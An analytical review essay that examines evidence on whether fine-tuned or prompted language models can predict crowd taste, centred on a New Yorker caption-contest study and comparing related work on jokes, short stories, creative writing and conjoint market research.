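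The best expert's scores don't fit the study as described. The paper's appendix reports a score of 85.33%, which is impossible on 50 pairs because each pair is worth two percentage points. A score of 128 out of 150 would give that percentage and the reported standard error of 2.9 points. The figures for the harder test, 68.0% with a standard error of 3.8 points, also fit 102 out of 150. The paper doesn't explain where 150 judgments could have come from.

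The 85.33% also can't be one of the five scores behind the 78.00% average if the other four experts judged 50 pairs each. The five scores would have to add up to 390, which leaves 304.67 for the other four. With 50 pairs, each of those four scores would be a multiple of two, so they couldn't add up to 304.67.

Even without this problem, the best of five scores would be a poor guide to what an expert can do. If all five experts had a true accuracy of 78% and made their mistakes independently, the highest of their scores on 50 pairs each would average about 85%. According to the main text, Mankoff performed best and the model fell slightly short of him. But according to the appendix, the best expert was chosen separately for each test, and choosing the top scorer afterwards favours whoever was lucky.

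According to a table caption in the first version of the paper, the tuned model outperformed the best expert, but the table showed 82.4% for the model and 85.33% for the expert. In the final version, the claim is only that the model outperforms several experts.

The experts often disagreed. Two of them picked the same caption 77.3% of the time on the easier test and 67.7% on the harder one. The kappas were 0.36 and 0.23, which the appendix calls fair to moderate and the main text calls strong. These are low for those percentages. If both answers were equally common, 77.3% agreement would give a kappa of 0.55. A kappa of 0.36 implies that chance would have produced 64% agreement, which would happen if about three-quarters of the answers were the same option. The paper doesn't report how the answers were distributed.

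Human scores also depend heavily on who is judging. The paid workers recruited by Zhang and colleagues scored 61% on the easier kind of pair, while the three people tested by Hessel and colleagues, two of whom were co-authors, scored 83.7% on somewhat different pairs. Because human scores vary so much, matching five particular experts doesn't mean reaching a fixed human standard.

Experts may also have a larger advantage on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues asked a former New Yorker cartoon editor to compare a contest's top ten captions with the ten ranked 1000–1009. He picked the higher-ranked group 94% of the time, while GPT-4 Turbo's best result was 77.5%. The caption study doesn't report how well the tuned model compares groups of captions. A simpler check would be to score the tuned model on the 100 pairs that the experts judged, so that both were tested on the same pairs.

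### Surface cues

A model can agree with the crowd without understanding the jokes if popular captions tend to differ from unpopular ones in superficial ways, probably including length. *Do you want to win The New Yorker’s Cartoon Caption Contest?*, an analysis on a humour researcher's website, found that captions with fewer words were more likely to make the editors' shortlist. *Inside Jokes*, a study by Shahaf, Horvitz and Mankoff that predates large language models, examined how a caption's language affects how funny people find it. Its classifier picked the funnier caption in 69% of pairs, which is close to prompted GPT-4o's result in the caption study, although the two studies used different pairs.

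To guard against such cues, Hessel and colleagues matched the two captions in each pair on word count, character count, amount of punctuation and a text-only estimate of quality. The estimate came from a smaller model trained to distinguish a contest's top 1,000 captions from its bottom 1,000, which it did with 65% accuracy. T5-11B still picked the crowd's favourite 59.4% of the time from the captions alone.

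Zhou and colleagues don't report any matching of this kind or a simple baseline, such as always choosing the shorter caption or fine-tuning GPT-4o on captions without the cartoon descriptions. The closest thing to a simpler trained judge comes from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues. Their reward models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and agreed with the crowd on 72% to 74% of pairs. Those pairs could come from anywhere in the ranking as long as their ratings were far enough apart, so the results aren't directly comparable with 84.7%.

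Part of the gain from fine-tuning may come from GPT-4o learning surface cues, such as brevity or polish. Shorter captions win slightly more often, and the model could easily have learned this from 5,580 training pairs, whereas five examples in a prompt are too few to show it.

Surface cues can't be the whole explanation, though. The tuned model gained 1.1 or 3.4 points, depending on the version of the paper, from a more accurate description of the cartoon, and a judge that looked only at the wording of the captions would have gained nothing. The tuned model gained more from the explanations, which discuss how each caption relates to the scene. It is unknown how the remaining accuracy divides between wording and humour. Fine-tuning a second copy of GPT-4o on captions alone would have given a good estimate.

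Favoring short captions may not make a judge much worse at predicting the crowd's choices, because people may really prefer them. The former New Yorker editor who evaluated AI-written captions for Zhang and colleagues complained that they were too verbose, and said he found the human ones better phrased and more concise "even independent from being funny". The preference matters more if the judge is used to train a caption-writing model, which could learn to write captions that are short and polished but not funny.

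### Captions the model may have seen before

Both GPT-4o and o1-preview, the model that wrote the explanations, may have seen some of the winning captions during their original training. The New Yorker publishes its finalists, and the full ratings are on the internet. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o reached only 71.3% in the main comparison despite the same exposure, so any memory of the captions didn't help much on its own. Fine-tuning could have made that memory more useful by teaching the model that captions it recognises tend to win.

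A rough calculation suggests that recognising published finalists explains at most part of the 13.4-point gain. Each contest has three finalists, so a winning caption drawn at random from the top ten is a finalist at most 30% of the time. Suppose the original GPT-4o was right on 71.3% of the pairs won by a finalist, as on the rest, and fine-tuning let it recognise every finalist. Its overall accuracy would rise by 0.30 × 28.7, or 8.6 points. The real contribution is probably smaller, because full recognition is an extreme assumption. Accuracy also rose on the harder test, although finalists should be rare among captions ranked 30–39. The calculation doesn't cover the possibility that GPT-4o had seen the full table of ratings.

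Zhou and colleagues don't report testing whether their models had memorized the captions. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) describes a test that would suit captions well. It used headlines from a public archive, of which only the winners had appeared on the site. The researchers gave a model the first half of each of 600 headlines and asked it to write the rest. The base model completed 0.17% of them exactly and a fine-tuned version completed none, and neither reproduced winners more often than losers.

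The headline researchers ran this check on their own model but not on the commercial judges they also tested. The check would detect only word-for-word recall, and a model might recognize a caption it can't complete. But it doesn't require a model's weights or training data, so anyone who still has access to GPT-4o could run it on the caption contest.

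## How does fine-tuning compare with prompting?

On the easier caption test, the fine-tuned GPT-4o scored 8.2 to 14.5 points higher than the prompted versions, depending on the prompt. The prompts differed mainly in the persona they gave the model.

### Personas

Zhou and colleagues wrote eleven personas and put each one in the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the task. One asked the model to play a white male lawyer in his fifties who grew up in New York City and had read the magazine ever since. Another described a computer science PhD student who had entered every contest for three years. Two were based on real people, Bob Mankoff and the eight-time contest winner Larry Wood. The researchers also tested an empty system prompt. Every version included five solved examples and o1-preview's explanations of the captions. The table shows agreement with the crowd on 10-vs-1000,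 in per cent.

| System prompt | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female lawyer | 76.5 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 59.0 |
| Male lawyer | 75.0 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 51.0 |
| Empty | 73.5 | 70.0 | 68.0 | 47.0 |
| Computer science PhD student | 73.5 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 49.0 |
| Bob Mankoff | 73.5 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Sociologist and psychologist | 73.5 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 61.0 |
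| Literature student | 73.5 | 58.0 | 72.0 | 51.0 |
| Larry Wood | 73.0 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 57.0 |
| Contest judge | 73.0 | 58.0 | 67.5 | 55.0 |
| Cartoon author | 71.5 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 46.0 |
| New Yorker audiences | 71.3 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 61.5 |
| New Yorker editors | 70.2 | 61.0 | 69.0 | 61.5 |

GPT-4o's scores for the audience and editor personas come from the full test. Every other score comes from a subset of 200 pairs, which gives a score of 73.5% a standard error of about 3 points:

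√(0.735 × 0.265 / 200) = 0.031

Comparing two prompts on the same 200 pairs is a little more precise, because the hard cases are the same for both. Suppose the female lawyer prompt and the empty prompt led to different answers on 24 of the pairs (12%). The lawyer prompt's three-point lead would then mean that its answers were right on 15 of the 24 and the empty prompt's on 9. If the two prompts were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 31% of the time.

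The female lawyer was also the best of the ten prompts given to GPT-4o on the 200 pairs. The ten averaged 73.7%. If all ten were equally good, and any two gave different answers on about 12% of pairs, we would expect the best score by chance to be about 76.3%, almost exactly what the lawyer prompt scored. GPT-4o's results are therefore what we would expect if the personas made no difference to its accuracy, although a test this small could easily miss effects of two or three points. The audience persona's score of 71.3% doesn't show that it was worse than an empty prompt either, because the two scores come from different sets of pairs.

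Zhou and colleagues conclude that personas had minimal impact, which fits the results for GPT-4o but not o3-mini. o3-mini scored 70.0% with an empty prompt and did worse with each of the eleven personas, averaging 61.2%. Gemini's scores ranged from 46.0% to 61.5%. Personas probably changed these models' answers, but didn't reliably move them towards the crowd's choices.

The 200-pair scores may also be a poor guide to the full test. With its best persona, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 74.0% on the 200 pairs but 65.8% on the full test, and Gemini scored 61.5% and 51.8%. According to the paper, the full-test scores use the "best persona", but GPT-4o's score comes from the audience persona, which was not its best, so the other models' scores may come from the audience persona too.

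### What 88% agreement means

Zhou and colleagues also report that the PhD student persona agreed with the other personas on 88% of pairs. They take this similarity as a sign of a "fundamental defect" in how language models understand the preferences of individuals and subgroups.

Some of this agreement is unavoidable, since two judges who are usually right will usually agree. If two personas each match the crowd on 73.5% of pairs and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 61%:

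0.735² + 0.265² = 0.540 + 0.070 = 0.610

The two personas agree on 88% of pairs. Both pick the more popular caption on 67.5% of pairs and the less popular one on 20.5%, and each is alone in picking the more popular caption on 6%. So when one persona picks the less popular caption, the other does too 77% of the time, which suggests that the persona only slightly changes how the model judges humour.

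Nobody knows how often real lawyers and PhD students disagree about these captions, so the figure doesn't show how much the personas should have differed. The five experts in the caption study agreed with one another on 77.3% of the easier pairs. If each persona stands for one person, 88% agreement looks too high. But if it stands for the typical member of a group, 88% could be right or even too low, because averaging removes individual quirks and the captions in these pairs are far apart in the crowd's ranking.

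The design also pushed the personas toward similar answers. All eleven mention the New Yorker or its contest, so they describe different kinds of fan rather than people with very different tastes. Each persona also saw five examples marked with the crowd's choice, so even the PhD student persona was shown the crowd's answer as the right one. A fairer test of whether personas can differ would leave the examples out or mark them with that group's own choices. It would also run the same prompt twice. If GPT-4o gave the same answer both times on only 90% of pairs, personas that agreed with each other on 88% would have added almost no further disagreement.

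Measuring a model's accuracy against the crowd's judgments can't establish whether it imitated a persona faithfully. A model that perfectly imitated a literature student would disagree with the crowd wherever literature students do, and each of those disagreements would be scored as a mistake.

### Longer life stories

One response is that a single sentence is too little to define a person. *Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) presents a survey-simulation platform that replaces such sentences with backstories, which are life histories several paragraphs long. A language model wrote 34,907 of them by answering questions from the American Voices Project, a large interview study. The platform estimates each narrator's age, income, religion and other traits from the story, so a researcher can select simulated people to match a target population.

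They tried this on 49 New Yorker contests. They showed Gemini 2.5 Flash each cartoon with two captions and had it choose the funnier one 20 times, first with backstories and then with short demographic descriptions. The majority choice matched the human winner in 59.2% of contests with backstories and 51.0% with short descriptions, a difference of only four contests. The 95% confidence intervals (45–72% and 37–64%) overlap heavily.

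A more sensitive measure is the share of the 20 choices that went to the human winner. With backstories, it rose from 52.0% to 59.8%, a gain of 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 12.8). Backstories probably helped, but they only raised the model from near chance to somewhat better than chance.

The simulated voters still seem to have made similar choices. If each of the 20 choices had an independent 59.8% chance of being right on every cartoon, the majority would be right about 80% of the time, because individual mistakes would tend to cancel out. The majority was actually right 59.2% of the time, no better than a single choice. Differences in difficulty between cartoons would account for part of this gap, but the backstories evidently didn't vary the choices enough to make the majority more accurate. Yu and colleagues don't break the caption results down by group, so the experiment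 can't show whether simulated lawyers chose as real ones do.

### Newer and stronger models

A stronger model might already know what the crowd likes. Zhou and colleagues gave eight other models the same kind of prompt as GPT-4o.

| Prompted model | 10-vs-1000 (%) | 30-vs-300 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 56.2 |
| o1 | 69.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.5 | 56.0 |
| o3 | 67.0 | 55.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.4 | 53.7 |
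| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.8 | 54.0 |
| o3-mini | 60.7 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4 | 51.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 51.8 | 50.6 |

Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the prompted GPT-4o's lead over o1 on the easier test may be due to chance. But none of the newer models did better than GPT-4o on that test, even though o1 and o3 are far stronger at mathematics and programming. The tuned GPT-4o scored 84.7%, well ahead of them all. On the harder test, it led the best prompted model, o1, by five points, a little over two standard errors of the difference.

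Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4%, which is surprisingly low for such a capable model. The prompt asked for a single letter, which may have suited some models better than others. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often each model chose option A, which would show whether the weak scores came from favoring one position.

These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Later work on the contest uses different set-ups. For example, *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026) shows models the cartoon itself and asks which caption is funnier, without a persona or solved examples, so its scores can't be added to the table. The flat results up to o3 are some reason to doubt that general ability alone closes the gap, but they don't rule it out for current models.

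### Five examples against 5,580

The comparison was also uneven in a more basic way, because the prompted models saw five labelled pairs while the tuned model learned from 5,580. Fine-tuning on thousands of labels beat prompting with five, but this result doesn't show whether the advantage came from the number of labels or from changing the weights.

Five examples can teach the answer format, but very little about taste. Suppose the crowd prefers the caption with the simpler wording in 60% of pairs. A sample of five pairs has a 32% chance of showing the opposite preference. With 300 pairs, that chance falls to about one in 5,000. A prompt with a few hundred examples could therefore reveal several such regularities, if the model noticed them. GPT-4o can read about 128,000 tokens at once, enough for 200 examples of 500 tokens each, but the customer pays for the examples again with every judgment.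 Zhou and colleagues didn't try such a long prompt, although their whole project cost only about $4,000.

More examples might still not be enough. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies how a simplified mathematical model of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, adapts to a new kind of person from examples in its prompt. It finds a limitation when the examples record only which option won. Adding people's response times removes this limitation, because they carry information about how strong each preference is. With the caption data, each example could instead include both captions' average ratings, so that the model could tell a clear win from a narrow one.

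The other untried approach is automatic prompt optimisation, in which software proposes new instructions, tests them on labelled examples and keeps the ones that work. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, 2026) reviews several such methods. EvoPrompt evolves a population of prompts, using a language model to generate the mutations. GEPA has a model review how a prompt performed and revise it. HPSS, designed for AI judges, searches separately over parts of the prompt such as the criteria, the scoring scale and their order. Any of these could have used the 5,580 caption pairs to write a better prompt than "judge as the audience would".

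*Align-Pro* (2025) examines whether an optimised prompt can perform as well as fine-tuning, and notes that there is little theory on the question. It develops a mathematical framework for measuring how far the prompt falls short. The size of the shortfall for human taste has to be found empirically, and the best evidence comes from a study in which both approaches had plenty of labels.

### What written criteria miss

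*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares what a model can learn about people's preferences from programs, written criteria and the raw data. The dataset contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments from seven fields, including humour, fiction, academic papers and computer code. The judgments are ones people had already made, such as upvotes, prizes and editors' choices. Each of the 42 tasks is to predict which texts people favoured.

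For every task they build three predictors:

- The first uses only programs, which can check things like a text's length or whether a piece of code passes its tests.
- The second adds written criteria. Search methods look at labelled texts and propose qualities that might explain people's choices, such as "misdirection and reveal" for jokes. An AI judge, usually Gemma-4-31B, scores each text on each criterion, and a trained model learns how much weight each score deserves.
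- The third, the full model, is Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the texts and the human choices, in some versions with the criterion scores added.

They measure performance by AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen favoured text above a randomly chosen unfavoured one. Guessing gives 0.50, as it does for pairwise agreement. The difference between the full model and the written criteria is the articulability gap. Dividing it by the full model's lead over guessing allows comparisons between easy and hard tasks. For upvotes on r/Jokes, a joke forum on Reddit, the criteria reach 0.721 and the full model 0.760:

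(0.760 − 0.721) / (0.760 − 0.50) = 0.15

Written criteria miss about 15% of what the full model can predict about the popularity of jokes. For short stories on another Reddit forum, the criteria reach 0.665 and the full model 0.792, and the criteria miss 43% of what the full model can predict. The averages below come from 19 of the tasks.

| Field | Predictable preference that written criteria miss (%) |
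|---|---|
| Peer review | 39 |
| Creative writing | 39 |
| Humour | 15 |
| Computer code | 14 |
| Comments on proposed regulations | 14 |
| Mathematics | 12 |
| Press releases | 11 |

This is a much fairer comparison than the one in the caption study, because the criteria come from the labels and another round of training sets their weights. Spangher and colleagues also tested whether adding criteria or improving the AI judge would close the gap. Increasing the number of criteria for short stories from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimate that it would level off at 0.668. Better prompts for the judge added at most 0.05 on any task, and they estimate that an ideal judge would add at most 0.031. Neither change would close the story gap of 0.127.

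When the two predictors ranked thousands of AI-written stories, the one based on written criteria favoured rising action, a strong payoff and plenty of dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and a distinctive voice. All of these qualities can be named in written criteria, and one criterion was whether a story reads aloud without stumbling. The harder part seems to be recognising how much rhythm or ambiguity these readers enjoy, which thousands of examples can show better than a sentence can. When the two predictors picked different favourites from the same group of stories on the story forum, readers' own choice matched the full model's pick 1.5 times as often as the criteria's.

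The gap tends to be larger when more people take part in a judgment. Across 28 tasks, the number of people behind each decision had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the share that the criteria missed. Spangher and colleagues connect this to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, norms that a group shares but cannot fully state. If the pattern holds for captions, which thousands of people rate, instructions should miss much of the crowd's taste.

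But the correlation is weak evidence for that explanation, because the number of judges mostly reflects the kind of decision. One person accepts an answer on a help forum, about four reviewers assess a paper, and a crowd votes on a story. Expert selections had the smallest gaps and crowd votes the largest, but experts also choose differently from crowds. For example, they may have to defend their choices, which would favour reasons they can put into words. On its own, the number of judges predicts only about 15% of the variation between tasks.

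One of their checks also bears on whether adding examples to a prompt would help. They gave the criteria-based predictor the labels of the most similar texts in the training data, judged by shared words. This closed 12% of the gap for short stories and none of it for jokes, where the labels of similar jokes predicted popularity no better than guessing. This suggests that adding a few similar-looking jokes to a prompt wouldn't achieve much. Prompts with many examples might still help, because a language model could find deeper similarities than shared words.

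### Why would jokes be easier to explain than captions?

Spangher and colleagues expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words, and were surprised when written criteria captured about 85% of what was predictable about upvotes on r/Jokes. This seems to conflict with the caption study, where fine-tuning succeeded and instructions added little. However, Spangher and colleagues' humour results don't include captions. They collected caption data but left it out of comparisons between fields because none of their models could see the cartoons.

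The conflict is also smaller than it looks, because the two studies report their results on different scales. With explanations, prompted GPT-4o scored 76% in one experiment and tuned GPT-4o scored 84.7%. On the scale used for jokes, prompting captured 75% of the tuned model's lead over guessing:

(76 − 50) / (84.7 − 50) = 0.75

Prompts captured 61% of fine-tuning's gain on the easier captions, based on the 71.3% from the main comparison, but only 48% on the harder test. They did so without any search for better criteria. The measures aren't identical, since the caption judge compares two texts directly and the joke predictors score them one at a time.

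That search could explain much of the remaining difference. Spangher and colleagues call humour articulable in the sense that criteria can capture it after software has analysed the labels. They don't mean that someone could write the right instructions in advance. The distinction matters in another of their humour tasks, predicting the winning jokes in a television show's hashtag game. Their initial criteria reached an AUC of only 0.529. After several rounds in which software proposed new criteria from the labelled entries, the AUC rose to 0.703, close to the full model's 0.732. Only 80 of the 924 scored entries were winners, so these figures are uncertain, but the improvement is large. A persona prompt is more like the initial criteria, because it doesn't specify what the audience values.

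In the joke study, Spangher and colleagues also removed cues that the caption study left in, by comparing popular and unpopular jokes of similar length, format and topic and adjusting for other features unrelated to quality. Any points the tuned GPT-4o gained from cues such as length would add to fine-tuning's lead in the caption study, but such gains would mostly disappear in the joke study. The joke forum's full model was also much smaller than GPT-4o, and a stronger model might have learned more of what the criteria missed.

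The amount of data probably matters too, but its effect could go either way. The joke forum supplied 383,786 labelled jokes, far more than the 5,580 caption pairs. More data lets the full model learn subtler patterns, which should widen the gap. It also helps the search for criteria and the weighting of their scores, which should narrow it. On short stories, Spangher and colleagues trained one version of the model on the stories themselves and another on written descriptions of them:

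| Training stories | AUC from descriptions | AUC from the stories |
|---|---|---|
| About 6,000 | 0.746 | 0.714 |
| About 24,000 | 0.763 | 0.787 |
| All, about 77,000 | 0.771 | 0.802 |

On the smallest set (6,000 stories), the descriptions worked better, perhaps because they pointed the model to what mattered when it had too few examples to find it alone. With more data, the raw text worked better. The caption study had a similar number of training pairs (5,580), and its tuned model improved by 5.3 points on the easier test when it received written explanations. At that size, combining written explanations with labels may work best. The study did not test a prompt written by software from the same pairs, which might come closer to the tuned model than any of the eleven personas did.

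## Do the gains appear on other subjective tasks, and how much data do they need?

The gain in the caption study could be specific to that contest or to GPT-4o. The closest thing to a replication is *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, which used the same contest with open-weight models. Vural, Kukul and colleagues trained the 7, 32 and 72 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images as well as text.

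### A replication with open-weight models

The training had three stages:

1. The model continued its original training, predicting the next word, on 6.3 million tokens of text. About 71% of it came from podcasts, commentaries and books about cartoon captions, and the rest was general text.
2. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to reason aloud before answering. It used 5,163 examples from 736 cartoons. In 2,955 of them the task was to pick the funnier of two captions, and in the others it was to match a caption to its cartoon. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the reasoning. Its prompt could include the right answer and an instruction to argue for it.
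3. In reinforcement learning on the same examples, the model wrote its own reasoning and earned a reward. The right answer counted for 40% of the maximum. The rest came equally from following the format, referring to what was in the cartoon, and the style of the chosen caption. The cartoon and style rewards counted only when the answer was right.

The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge picked the preferred caption. The older test comes from Hessel and colleagues.

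| Judge | Older ranking test | 10-vs-1000 | 30-vs-300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, direct prompt | 49.9 | 52.0 | 44.6 |
| Qwen 32B, step-by-step prompt | 57.7 | 49.7 | 48.9 |
| Qwen 32B, step-by-step prompt with examples | 54.0 | 55.4 | 48.0 |
| Qwen 32B, trained | 68.1 | 62.9 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 72B, direct prompt | 55.6 | 53.7 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 72B, trained | 76.1 | 62.6 | 50.9 |
| o3, prompted | 62.9 | 69.1 | 54.6 |
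| 21 student volunteers | 65.6 | 54.7 | 52.3 |
| One expert | 100.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 |

Training raised the 72B model's score by 20.5 points on the older test, 8.9 on 10-vs-1000 and 0.6 on 30-vs-300. The two newer tests resemble those in the caption study but are smaller, with 350 pairs from 35 cartoons each, so a score has a standard error of at least 2.6 points. The trained model is clearly better than guessing on the easier test, 10-vs-1000, but there is no sign that it beats guessing on the harder one, 30-vs-300.

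The step-by-step prompts, which had the model reason before it answered, did not match the gains from training. The trained 32B model beat the best of these prompts by 10.4 points on the older test, 7.4 on 10-vs-1000 and 4.3 on 30-vs-300, although the last difference could easily be due to chance. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped on one test and hurt on the other two. Vural and colleagues ran these controls on the 7B and 32B models but not on the 72B model.

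They name the second stage as the main source of improvement, but the third seems to have helped the 7B model more. On its own, the second stage raised caption matching from 42.7% to 47.0%, while the third raised it to 56.7%. They also chose the weights of the four rewards by comparing the 7B model's scores on the same tests they report, which probably inflates those scores a little.

### Why did GPT-4o do so much better?

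The fine-tuned GPT-4o scored 84.7% on its version of the easier test, 22 points more than the fine-tuned 72B Qwen model. Most of that gap, 17.6 points, existed before fine-tuning, when prompted GPT-4o scored 71.3% and prompted Qwen scored 53.7%. Fine-tuning then added 13.4 points to GPT-4o's score and 8.9 to Qwen's. Much of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's ability to judge captions therefore came from the base model, or from the descriptions and explanations in its prompt.

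Qwen had to work from the cartoon itself, whereas GPT-4o received a description that people had checked. To see how much this mattered, Vural and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort the 72B model's mistakes by cause. It attributed 34 of the 131 mistakes on the easier test to misreading the picture and 49 to misunderstanding the joke. If the model had got all 34 of those pairs right, it would have scored 72.3%:

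(219 + 34) / 350 = 0.723

That would close less than half of the gap. Other results also suggest that images aren't the main problem. DeepSeek-R1 received written descriptions instead of images and still scored only 56.9%. o3 scored 69.1% from images and, in the caption study, 67.0% from corrected text.

The two models also learned from different training pairs. GPT-4o learned from 5,580 pairs, all drawn from the same ranges of ranks as its test pairs. Qwen learned from about half as many, and these were probably more like the pairs in the older test, where the better caption is often an editors' finalist. That would explain why Qwen's score rose more than twice as much on the older test as on 10-vs-1000. Training Qwen on the caption study's pairs and descriptions would show how much of the gap comes from the base model, but nobody has done this.

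The expert, a member of the research team with long experience of New Yorker captions, answered every item correctly on the older tests but agreed with the crowd on only 60% and 40% of pairs on the newer ones. Vural and colleagues attribute this to a difference between editors, who look for originality and craft, and the public. That is plausible, but the finalists are published, so the expert may have remembered them. The newer scores may also rest on very few answers. The volunteers answered 15 questions per task. If the expert did the same, the scores represent nine and six right answers, and the 95% confidence intervals would be about 32% to 84% and 16% to 68%. These are wide enough to include the averages of the five experts in the caption study.

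### Short stories

Stories provide better evidence because the datasets are larger. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a shared prompt, and treats the story with more upvotes as the preferred one. It has 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing, and all the test stories were posted after the training ones.

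Upvotes reflect more than quality, so the researchers filtered the pairs. Both stories needed at least ten upvotes, and their upvote counts had to differ by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the later story, because earlier stories have more time to collect votes. The longer story still won 65% of the time, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

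| Judge | Agreement with upvotes (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained to score stories | 78 |
| Best judge trained to reason first | 74 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 71.0 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompted | 59.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 58.1 |

Training improved the small Llama model by about 20 points, putting it five points ahead of the best commercial model. With 2,480 test pairs, a five-point difference is about four standard errors. The comparison was fair to the prompted judges, although they saw no solved examples. Fein and colleagues wrote several prompts, including some that asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, and kept the one that did best on 500 training pairs. They also tried automatic prompt optimisation, but it produced worse prompts than their own.

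The advantage shrank on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the trained Llama model picked the best and worst in each set, and 10 to 13 crowd workers compared the two. The workers chose the story the model ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. Part of the fall from 78% is unavoidable, because the 57% counts individual votes and individuals differ from the crowd. But these were the extremes of 64 stories, so a model that predicted the workers' taste well should have found pairs on which most of them agreed.

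### Writing without obvious flaws

A judge can do well on many preference tests by noticing mistakes. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this with a benchmark of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of AI-written texts, ranging from poems to advertisements. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the texts for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the instructions. Trained annotators then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The benchmark included a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

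They tested 14 prompted models, which averaged 53.9%, and four reward models that output a score directly, which averaged 52.7%. They call both averages indistinguishable from chance, but some individual models scored well above it. Doubao-1.5-Pro, a commercial model from ByteDance, reached 68.7% in English with only a prompt. One reward model reached 62.6%, almost nine standard errors above guessing on 1,200 pairs. The English results for two other reward models are identical in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error, so the 52.7% average may be slightly off.

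None of these models had learned from the annotators' own preferences. The benchmark therefore shows that training on other people's judgments, often of correctness and safety, transfers poorly to creative quality, but not how well a model would do after fine-tuning on a few thousand of these pairs.

RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing, scored highest, with 81.8% in English. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging taste may require such reasoning. But two other models of the same type scored between 50% and 63%, and RRM-7B, which also reasons first, scored 44.7% on the benchmark in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Something else about the best model, such as its training data, must explain much of its lead.

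How a judge learns to reason seems to matter more than whether it reasons. In *LitBench*, training a judge on explanations written by GPT-4.1 lowered its accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared ways of teaching a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reason about the same kind of story pairs, using labels from a larger trained judge rather than directly from votes. Before training, the model agreed with that judge on 60.0% of pairs. Training it to imitate a larger model's reasoning raised agreement to 64.7%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts without prescribing the reasoning, raised it to 83.2%. Reinforcement learning also helped more than imitation in the caption results.

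### Consumer choices

In conjoint analysis, market researchers ask people to choose between products whose features vary, then use the choices to estimate how much weight people give to each feature. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models for Market Research*, tested whether GPT-4o could supply some of the answers. They used a survey from July 2020 in which 1,971 American adults chose between hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines that differed in seven features, including efficacy, side effects and country of origin.

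They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 50 of these answers and compared it with the original model under three prompts. In the basic prompt, they asked the model to answer like a random person. In the second, they led it through the features one by one (chain-of-thought prompting), and in the third, they showed it ten real answers (few-shot prompting). Each version answered 1,000 questions. The first column of results shows how the error in the estimated weights changed when they used only GPT-4o's answers instead of 50 human ones.

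| GPT-4o version | Change in error, GPT-4o's answers alone (points) | Human answers saved after correction, starting from 50 (%) | The same, starting from 200 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | +15.7 | 77.9 | 9.4 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | +20.6 | 78.8 | 15.1 |
| Few-shot prompt | +12.5 | 79.4 | 13.0 |
| Fine-tuned on 50 answers | +4.8 | 79.8 | 24.9 |

Fine-tuning made GPT-4o's answers much more useful than any prompt did, but a thousand answers from the fine-tuned model were still worse than 50 from people. Having the model reason through the features made its answers worse, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because it made the model more rational than real respondents. Oddly, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo with the basic prompt did better than every version of GPT-4o, and its answers alone gave a smaller error than the 50 human ones.

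The savings in the last two columns depend on a statistical correction. A small neural network learns from the human answers how people's choices differ from the model's, then uses the product features and GPT-4o's answer to estimate what people would have chosen. With this correction, every version greatly reduced the human data needed when human answers were scarce.

The percentages exaggerate how much the benefit depends on sample size. A saving of 79.8% means that 50 human answers plus GPT-4o's did as well as about 248 human answers alone:

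50 / (1 − 0.798) = 248

The same calculation gives 266 when starting from 200 answers. Across the study's four sample sizes, the estimate was as good as one based on 240 to 300 human answers when it used the fine-tuned model's corrected answers, and 210 to 240 when it used the basic prompt's. Fine-tuning therefore added the equivalent of about 20 to 60 human answers. This may overstate the benefit, because the results average 50 random draws of human answers but the paper describes only one fine-tuned model. If the model's 50 training answers weren't in a given draw, the fine-tuned version had up to 50 more human answers than the basic prompt did.

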